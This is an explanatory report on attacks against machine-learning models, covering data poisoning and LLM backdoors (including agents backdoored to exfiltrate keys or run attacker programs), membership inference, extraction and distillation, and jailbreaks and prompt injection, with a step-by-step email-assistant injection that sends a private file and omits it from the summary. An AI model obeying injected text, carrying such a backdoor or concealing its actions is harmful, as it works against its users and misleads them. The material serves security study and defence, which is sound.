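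The spam filter shows why planting a backdoor can take so few examples. Suppose a spammer invents the word "zorvex" and gets ten messages containing it into the training data as legitimate mail. Filters like this usually add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, "zorvex" therefore gets a weight of about ln(1/11), or −2.4. Adding the word to the message that scored 3.5 lowers its score to 1.1, below the threshold of 2.5.

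Ten messages have the same effect whether the provider trains on ten thousand emails or ten million, because nobody else uses the word. But the attack on "meeting" would need 1,000 poisoned messages instead of 100 if the collection were ten times as large, because the word would also appear in ten times as many genuine messages.

Testing the filter on ordinary mail would not reveal the backdoor, since ordinary mail never contains "zorvex".

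### Changing the model directly

Some attackers can change the model directly instead of tampering with its training data, which is called model poisoning. They can do this in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each phone, for example, trains a copy on its owner's messages and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls one phone can send any changes. If there are 1,000 phones, that update counts for only a thousandth of the average, but the attacker can compensate by making it 1,000 times as large, unless the server limits the size of updates. The server can't inspect the data behind an update because federated learning is designed to keep that data private.

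*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment on a related arrangement, in which different parties train different layers of one model. The attacker controlled one group of layers in a language model with a billion parameters and gradually added the backdoor. The attack succeeded in up to 94 percent of tests, but the attacker needed the original model and had to know exactly how the parties had divided the layers.

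A simpler route is to publish a model that already contains a backdoor and wait for somebody to build on it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that fix software. They trained the models to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker in response to a particular comment in the code. Before any further training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs.

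### Getting into web-scale data

Poisoning experiments usually start with the bad examples already in the training set. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an outsider could put them there.

The first exploits the way researchers share large image collections. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Anyone who wants the collection has to download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any image at the old address. The captions come from the published list, so the attacker in the LAION test could not edit them.

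At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of 0.01 percent of the images in any of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues studied, for no more than about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, this is about 40,000 images, forty times as many as the targeted attack replaced. An attacker also needs images with suitable captions, but the researchers allowed for this by using only images on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total.

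To find out whether people still download these collections, they bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

The second way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia copies it into a snapshot. Many developers train on these snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page. Volunteers normally undo vandalism within minutes, but if the software copies the page before they do, the edit stays in the snapshot.

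Wikipedia is a small part of the text from which language models learn. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comment sections, which exist all over the web. They simulated adding comments to real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and followed them through the software that prepares training data:

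1. About 3.4 percent of the pages had a comment section.
2. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the added comments.
3. The filters for language and quality then kept 5.5 percent of the pages with those comments.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who tried only pages with one would need roughly 6,300. The attacker would probably need more in practice, because Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, many of which block automated comments.

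### Why the number of documents matters

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

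Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

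Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of each token *w*ₜ given the ones before it. A perplexity of 200 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 200 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference to the attack.

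If an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, they would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. But if 250 are enough for both, a larger training set helps the attacker, because it draws on more websites where they could plant the documents.

The "zorvex" example suggests a reason. Clean text contains almost nothing about the trigger, so adding more clean text hardly weakens what the model has learned from the poison. This is only an analogy, since deep networks don't count words. Souly and colleagues mention another possible reason, that larger models learn more from each example.

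The same pattern appeared in their other experiments. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor worked more than 80 percent of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the fine-tuning results suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the amount of data, but extremely slowly.

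#### What the gibberish test leaves open

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is nearly harmless. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, before a model can follow instructions. It is also one of the simplest behaviours to teach, since any nonsense counts as success. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly unsafe code would be much more useful to an attacker, but might take many more examples. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, but they did so during fine-tuning, when an outsider has less chance of adding data.

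The 250-document figure also doesn't apply directly to other kinds of poison. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, so the two results together don't establish that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful backdoor, which made a model download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was only in the pre-training data.

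Their most successful trigger was an ordinary file path containing the name of a company. An attacker wouldn't need to plant this trigger, because it would occur naturally on that company's computers. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the harmful command in at least one of 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. This measure is generous, because a success rate of only 8 percent per try would produce the same result if all the prompts were equally vulnerable. However, an attacker would get many tries against an agent in daily use.

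That 0.1 percent amounted to about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which together contained slightly more text than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. With a different trigger, a string of rare characters, the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts. The same trigger had worked on 20 percent in a comparable run with 0.1 percent of the text poisoned. These were single runs, and all the models trained on the same amount of text, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this behaviour grows with the data. But they suggest that a few hundred documents are not enough for every backdoor.

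### Whether backdoors survive later training

After pre-training, developers fine-tune commercial language models and often train them further on people's preferences or with rewards for completing tasks. Poisoned web pages would matter much less if this later training reliably removed backdoors.

Further training on clean data sometimes removes or weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. However, the examples taught almost the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not have suitable ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a backdoor made models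 comply with harmful requests. Clean training on preferred and rejected answers deactivated it in models of three sizes.

Other backdoors last longer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, summarises a 2024 experiment that poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data with four aims. Three of the resulting behaviours survived later training to some extent: producing gibberish, spreading a false belief and revealing hidden prompts. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, mostly did not, possibly because safety training deals directly with such requests.

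Zhan and colleagues followed their password-stealing backdoor through two stages of clean training. They also tested an attacker who prepares the model before publishing it, so that the backdoor will last. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
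|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for fixing software correctly, left what remained almost unchanged.

The preparation makes the backdoor stronger and also makes clean training less likely to undo it. If *L*_b is the loss on the backdoor behaviour, *L*_c is the loss on the developer's clean data and η (eta) is the size of a training step, then one step of clean training changes the backdoor loss to roughly

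$$L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_b(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta)$$

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and each clean step weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore adjusts the model in advance so that the gradients conflict less. This requires some knowledge of the developer's plans. In these experiments, the attacker knew the kind of task the agent would perform and the software that would run it, but did not have the developer's data.

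How an attacker words the poison can matter as much. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the harmful behaviour in sample conversations with ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, such as a note about routine maintenance. After all the clean training, the backdoor planted by the demonstrations worked on 3.2 percent of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, while the backdoor planted by the prose worked on 92.7 percent. They suggest that clean training replaces a habitual response but doesn't correct a false belief. The prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like ordinary technical writing.

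The evidence conflicts on whether poisoning affects larger models more. The same backdoor from Hu and colleagues worked on 13.1 percent of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its rival, found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised the rate at which models favoured that company by about 19 percentage points at nearly every size. Afterwards, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion). The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the later training and the range of model sizes, so either trend might not hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

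## What can an attacker learn by querying a model?

An attacker who only sends a model inputs and reads its outputs can learn about the model or its training data. The simplest thing to learn is whether the training data included a particular record.

### Why outputs reveal training data

Models are often more confident about their training examples because training lowers the loss on them. Suppose a medical model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 98 percent for one patient and 60 percent for another. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.02 for the first patient and 0.51 for the second. The first patient's record is more likely to have been in the training data, but the case may just have been easier.

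Some of this is memorisation. Large networks can fit even randomly chosen labels, where there is no pattern to learn. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman showing that a model may have to memorise some labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. If only one patient in the training data had a certain rare disease, the model may have to memorise that patient's record to recognise the next case.

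A model can also reveal things about people who were never in its data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that links a visible trait to a genetic disease, so that anyone can infer that a stranger with the trait may have the disease. No useful model could prevent this, so the paper examines only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everybody else.

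### Membership inference as a guessing game

Researchers define membership inference as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they pick a new record from the same population.
3. The attacker sees the record and can query the model.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the training set.

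Random guessing is right half the time. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) measure how much better an attacker does:

$$\text{advantage}=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=2\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-1$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members.

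Their simplest attack needs one query. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is right. They proved that the advantage then equals the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. A classifier that gets 100 percent of its training records right and 90 percent of new ones gives the attacker an advantage of 0.10, or correct guesses 55 percent of the time. With a finer-grained loss, the attacker chooses a threshold τ (tau) and guesses "member" if

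$$L(\theta,x,y)<\tau$$

Overfitting, which means doing much better on the training data than on new data, is therefore enough to leak membership, but membership can also leak without it. Yeom and colleagues describe malicious training software that uses a secret key to compute an extra training example for each record. The finished model performs almost normally on new data, but anyone with the key can compute the extra example for a record and check whether the model has learned it.

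Shokri and colleagues had taken a more elaborate approach, in which the attacker trains several "shadow models" to imitate the target. The attacker chooses their training data, and so knows which records each model was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish a shadow model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records, and applies that classifier to the target's outputs.

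They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Its median accuracy was 94 percent against Google's service and 74 percent against Amazon's. Against Google's, it was still 90 percent when the attacker had no real data and trained the shadow models on synthetic records. On Texas hospital records, where membership is much more sensitive, accuracy was over 70 percent.

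### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack can be right 60 percent of the time and still be unable to identify any member with confidence. Suppose the challenger tests an attacker on 1,000 patients who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not:

| Loss on the patient's record | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 200 | 200 |
| Medium | 800 | 600 |
| High | 0 | 200 |

The attacker guesses "non-member" for patients with high losses and "member" for the rest. These guesses are correct for all 1,000 members and 200 of the non-members, or 60 percent of the patients.

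Now suppose the attacker wants a false-positive rate of only 1 percent, which allows 10 wrong accusations. If the attacker accuses the patients with the lowest losses, about 10 of the accusations will also be correct, because members and non-members are equally common in that group. This is 1 percent of all members and 1 percent of all non-members, the same as random guessing. The 60 percent came from recognising people who were not in the data.

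In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a real image classifier. The loss attack was right about 60 percent of the time overall. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, only 48 percent were members, while the 1 percent with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack never did better than chance at false-positive rates below 20 percent.

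They compare this with an attack that is certain about one person in 1,000 and guesses at random about the rest. Its accuracy of 50.05 percent looks harmless, but the attack completely exposes that one person. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold fails because records differ in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack instead asks how the model would treat this particular record with and without having trained on it. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that includes the record. Each one gives the correct label some probability *p*, which the attacker converts to a score:

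$$\phi=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not, and then compares how well each curve explains the target's score:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\phi_{\text{target}}\mid \text{trained on the record})}{p(\phi_{\text{target}}\mid \text{not trained on it})}$$

Suppose models that trained on an unusual record give it an average score of 4, and models that didn't give it an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 3 from the target model is then about 55 times as likely if it trained on the record. For an easy record, the averages might be 6 and 5.8, with the same standard deviation, and a score of 6 would be only 1.02 times as likely. The target model is more confident about the easy record, but that confidence is almost no evidence that it trained on it.

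On a classifier of small photographs, the three attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Overall accuracy | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as Shokri and colleagues used them | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Even the best of these results is less alarming when few of the people tested are members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom only 100 were in the training data. At the rates in the last row, the attacker would correctly identify about 8 members and wrongly identify about 10 other people as members. An attacker who already had a short list of likely members would do much better.

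### Reconstruction, properties and extraction

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. Other attacks recover information that the attacker doesn't have.

**Data reconstruction** recovers individual records from aggregate information. If a company reports that its ten employees earn £50,000 on average, then reports an average of £48,000 after one leaves, anyone can work out that the person who left earned £68,000. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim introduced attacks that do this systematically, using many statistics. The US Census Bureau studied the risk to its own data and, as a result, used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

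Reconstruction from classifiers is often less exact. Model inversion, for example, produces a typical member of a class, such as a generic face for a person's name, rather than a training photograph. Some methods recover real training examples, but they require the model's parameters or nearly all the other training data.

A related attack, attribute inference, infers a missing field in a record. The attacker might know everything in a patient's record except a genetic variant. Yeom and colleagues describe an attacker who tries each possible variant, compares the model's prediction with the patient's known result, and picks the most plausible variant given how common each one is. To measure how much the model leaks about its training data, they take the attacker's success rate on people in that data and subtract the success rate on people outside it.

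**Property inference** reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. Carlini and colleagues mention that a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin software could reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against two well-known security flaws.

**Training-data extraction** recovers actual training examples, usually text from a language model. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found an unusual type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering like a chatbot and sometimes output passages from its training data. They confirmed the source by searching for the passages in a large collection of web text. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing personal information. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the result doesn't indicate how much text an attacker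 could extract from a current one.

How much a model memorises depends heavily on the text. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book but little of most other books they tested. Famous books appear on the web many times, in full or as quotations, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Do membership tests work on language models?

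Most studies of this question report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC was below 0.6 for every type of text except computer code. They suggest two main reasons. Developers train these models on huge collections and go through the data only about once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise a typical passage. Text in the training data also overlaps with text outside it, because people quote and repeat one another. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia text held out of training also appeared in the training data.

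Earlier papers reported much better results, with AUCs around 0.8, but many broke the rule that members and non-members must come from the same population. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising recent topics. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "blind" test of this benchmark by Debeshee Das and colleagues. A classifier that only counted words, and never queried the language model, identified 94.7 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, far better than the best published attack.

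Wang and colleagues built a fairer test using the order of the training data. Developers shuffle the data before training, so text used before a given point comes from the same population as text used after it. The researchers took a copy of each model saved at such a point and treated the earlier text as members and the later text as non-members. Six attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance.

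These attacks all needed fairly little computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger one, the likelihood-ratio attack, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and trained more than 4,000 language models to run it. With models trained in the usual way, the AUC was clearly above chance but never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack much more effective. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass through the data to 0.797 after the tenth and last.

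Attacks that use little compute therefore fail partly because they are weak. But the stronger attack used 128 reference models, which serve as shadow models, and few outsiders could afford to train even one model comparable to a commercial chatbot.

Results also depend on the type of text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models that have up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on public data. The researchers matched members and non-members closely and checked that a word-counting classifier could not tell them apart. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, to allow for repetitive text that is easy to predict even if the model was not trained on it. Its AUC averaged 0.59 on pre-training text, not far above the results of Wang and colleagues, and 0.78 on data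 from a later stage that included curated maths problems. When the researchers deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite sound experiments. Tests that need little computation reveal little about an ordinary web page that a large model was trained on only once. Repeated or curated data is easier to detect, and the risk is probably greatest when a company repeatedly trains a model on a small set of sensitive records.

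#### Membership, memorisation and proof

Even a successful membership test may be weak evidence of memorisation. Of the 1,000 examples that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. They could not extract any of them in practice. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

Membership inference attacks can also understate the privacy risk. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a training passage, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member. This is correct under the strict definition of membership, but the unchanged part could still contain someone's address. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC do not measure the true risk of memorisation, and calls for benchmarks that combine several measures.

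Copyright owners want to use membership tests to prove that a company trained a model on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that this is statistically unsound. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often it gives a positive result for models that were not trained on the work. Measuring that rate would require retraining a large model without the work, which nobody outside the company can do.

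They propose alternatives, one of which is for the owner to plant a random "canary" in the work before publishing it. For example, the owner writes 1,000 random sentences and publishes only one, chosen at random. If the model later assigns the highest probability to the published sentence, there was a one in 1,000 chance of that happening by coincidence. Extracting the work from the model is also good evidence of training, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage that it never trained on.

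This objection matters much less to a criminal than to a court. A court needs to know how often the method is wrong, but a blackmailer looking for a clinic's patients may be satisfied with a list that is mostly right.

### Copying the model

In model extraction, the attacker wants the model's parameters or architecture rather than its data. An attacker can sometimes extract a simple model by solving equations. Suppose the four-word spam filter reported its score for each message. A message containing only "free" would score 2.0, the word's weight, and three more one-word messages would reveal the other weights. If the service reported a probability from a logistic model instead, the attacker would first convert it with the φ formula above. Copying a filter with 23,000 words exactly would take about 23,000 queries. Lowd and Meek's spammers saw only whether each message got through, so they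 needed far more queries and still learned much less about the model.

Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible. One reason is that different sets of parameters can produce identical outputs. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes none of the network's outputs, so no query can reveal the original order.

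The attacker can instead aim for a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same answers but may have different parameters. Jagielski and colleagues showed that this too is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every network. Attackers have still recovered the weights of some small networks and parts of larger ones. In 2024, a group including Nicholas Carlini recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI language models for less than $20.

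An approximate copy of a model is much easier to make than an exact one. The attacker trains a new model on the original's answers, like the substitutes that Biggio and colleagues used against malware detectors. The copy only has to agree with the original often enough for the attacker's purpose, which may be to compute adversarial examples or to sell a competing service.

### Distillation

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but most commercial providers do not want competitors to distil their models.

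On 23 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
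| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, using tools and coding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and alleges that the developers used resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account might not have stopped the developers. Many individual requests looked ordinary. Anthropic identified the campaigns from repetition, timing, shared payment methods and technical data about the requests.

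These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, and the company also uses them to argue for export controls on computer chips. It gives the number of exchanges but does not measure how much they improved the other models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes the accusation as part of a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

The alleged campaigns only partly fit NIST's category of model extraction. A company that trains on Claude's answers does not learn Claude's parameters or architecture, and Vassilev and colleagues list model extraction only under predictive AI, while Claude is generative. But they include learning-based methods among the extraction techniques, and they describe a copy with similar performance as a realistic aim.

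The privacy label fits distillation even less well than it fits other model theft, because the provider sends its answers to any paying customer. It fits better when a developer tries to reconstruct reasoning that the provider keeps hidden, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did. The fake accounts are ordinary fraud. It seems most accurate to call distillation approximate model copying and to treat the customer's permission as a separate question.

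## How do attacks change when a model generates text and takes actions?

A spammer who adds "thanks" to a message can only change how a filter classifies it. If a language model reads the message, the spammer can also put instructions in it, and the model may follow them. A chatbot that follows them may write something false, while an agent, which uses tools to carry out a model's outputs, may send somebody's files to a stranger.

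### One channel for instructions and data

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "You are a helpful financial assistant." The product's software joins the system prompt to the user's request and any documents needed, and passes everything to the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers may show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from everything in the sequence.

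Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of such products to this design, which has no separate channels for data and instructions. Prompt injection exploits it by placing untrusted text alongside instructions from someone with more authority, such as the developer. They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer's orders by inserting whatever the customer types in the "name" box into an SQL command. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command and may return every customer's orders.

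David C, a technical director at NCSC (the agency gives only the initial), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that this comparison is dangerous. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The website sends the command and the customer's text separately, and the database never treats the text as a command. This works because databases process commands and data differently. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise the system prompt, but that only makes it less likely to follow the wrong instructions. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

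The comparison also fails because people often want an assistant to act on requests in a document, such as a colleague's email asking for a meeting on Tuesday, whereas no customer needs a name to work as a database command. Even labelling the text perfectly as data would not determine which of those requests the assistant should carry out.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that someone without those permissions tricks into using them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do. This is a judgement about current language models, not a proof, so a different design might overcome the problem.

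### Who attacks and what they control

Several attacks on language models have similar names. They are easier to tell apart by who carries them out and what that person controls:

| Attack | Usual attacker | What the attacker controls | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The system's user | Their own messages | Get output that the developer has restricted |
| Prompt extraction | The system's user | Their own messages | Reveal the system prompt or other hidden text |
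| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | An email, document or web page that the system will read | Make the system work against its user |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Anyone able to retrain the model | The model's parameters | Remove refusals and other safeguards |

Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the system's main user through ordinary queries, including jailbreaks and prompt extraction. The narrower term "direct prompt injection" covers cases where the user's text competes with more trusted instructions, such as the system prompt. They define a jailbreak as a direct attack, but also list jailbreaking among indirect injection techniques, since a third party can hide a jailbreak in a web page. It seems clearest to use "jailbreak" for the aim of getting round restrictions, and "direct" or "indirect" for the route.

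#### Jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many jailbreaks exploit gaps in this training. Some set two of the model's objectives against each other. For example, a role-play prompt can use the model's training to follow instructions to make it less likely to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model understands but its safety training rarely covered, such as a cipher or a less common language. The spam filter has the same weakness with unusual combinations of words.

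Attackers can also search for jailbreaks automatically. With access to an open model's parameters, an attacker can use gradients to find a string of text that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, whatever the request. Words can't change by a tiny amount as pixels can, so the search swaps whole tokens. Some of these strings also work on commercial models whose parameters are secret. Another method needs only query access. One language model writes the jailbreak attempts, a second is the target, and a third judges the target's answers.

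#### Prompt extraction

A system prompt can be commercially valuable, and sometimes a user can get it just by asking. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 percent of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

Long prompts can leak too. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* reports that, within hours of Anthropic releasing the model on 1 September 2026, a jailbreak researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published more than 270,000 characters of text, describing it as the model's system prompt.

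#### Fine-tuning circumvention

Here the attacker retrains the model until it stops refusing, rather than relying on a clever prompt. They can do this on a downloaded copy or through a developer's public fine-tuning service. The training can weaken the developer's safeguards, just as clean training can weaken a backdoor. The change affects every later request to the retrained copy.

### An indirect injection, step by step

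Suppose somebody uses an email assistant that can read and send mail:

1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages.
2. The software fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input, after the system prompt and the user's request.
3. One message is from an attacker. It looks like a newsletter, but part of it is addressed to the assistant and asks it to find a private document and send it to an outside address.
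4. The model treats this as part of its task and outputs a request to use the email tool.
5. The software sends the document, because the request has the same form as one that the user wanted.
6. The assistant gives the user an ordinary summary that doesn't mention the document.

The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a password or access to the mail server. The user might open the message and notice nothing odd, because attackers can hide text from human readers, as Cisco Talos found in spam.

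An attacker can extract private data even if the assistant cannot send email. An assistant that can open web pages might request a page from the attacker's server and include the data in the web address. Some chat programs load images automatically, so an image address can carry the data without a click. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data through indirect injection without any action by the user.

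An assistant that cannot send anything out could still mislead its user. The attacker's message might tell it to leave an invoice out of the summary or to recommend a fraudulent website. The message might also keep the assistant busy with a long, pointless task. Vassilev and colleagues describe a message that tells the assistant to send copies of it to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

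### Why agents raise the stakes

The damage from an injection depends on what the model's outputs can do. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent writes software, an attacker could run their own code on a company's computers.

Agents also read more material from strangers. An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Every web page or file the agent opens is another place for an attacker to put instructions. Text from an early step can influence all the later ones, and the user often sees only the final answer.

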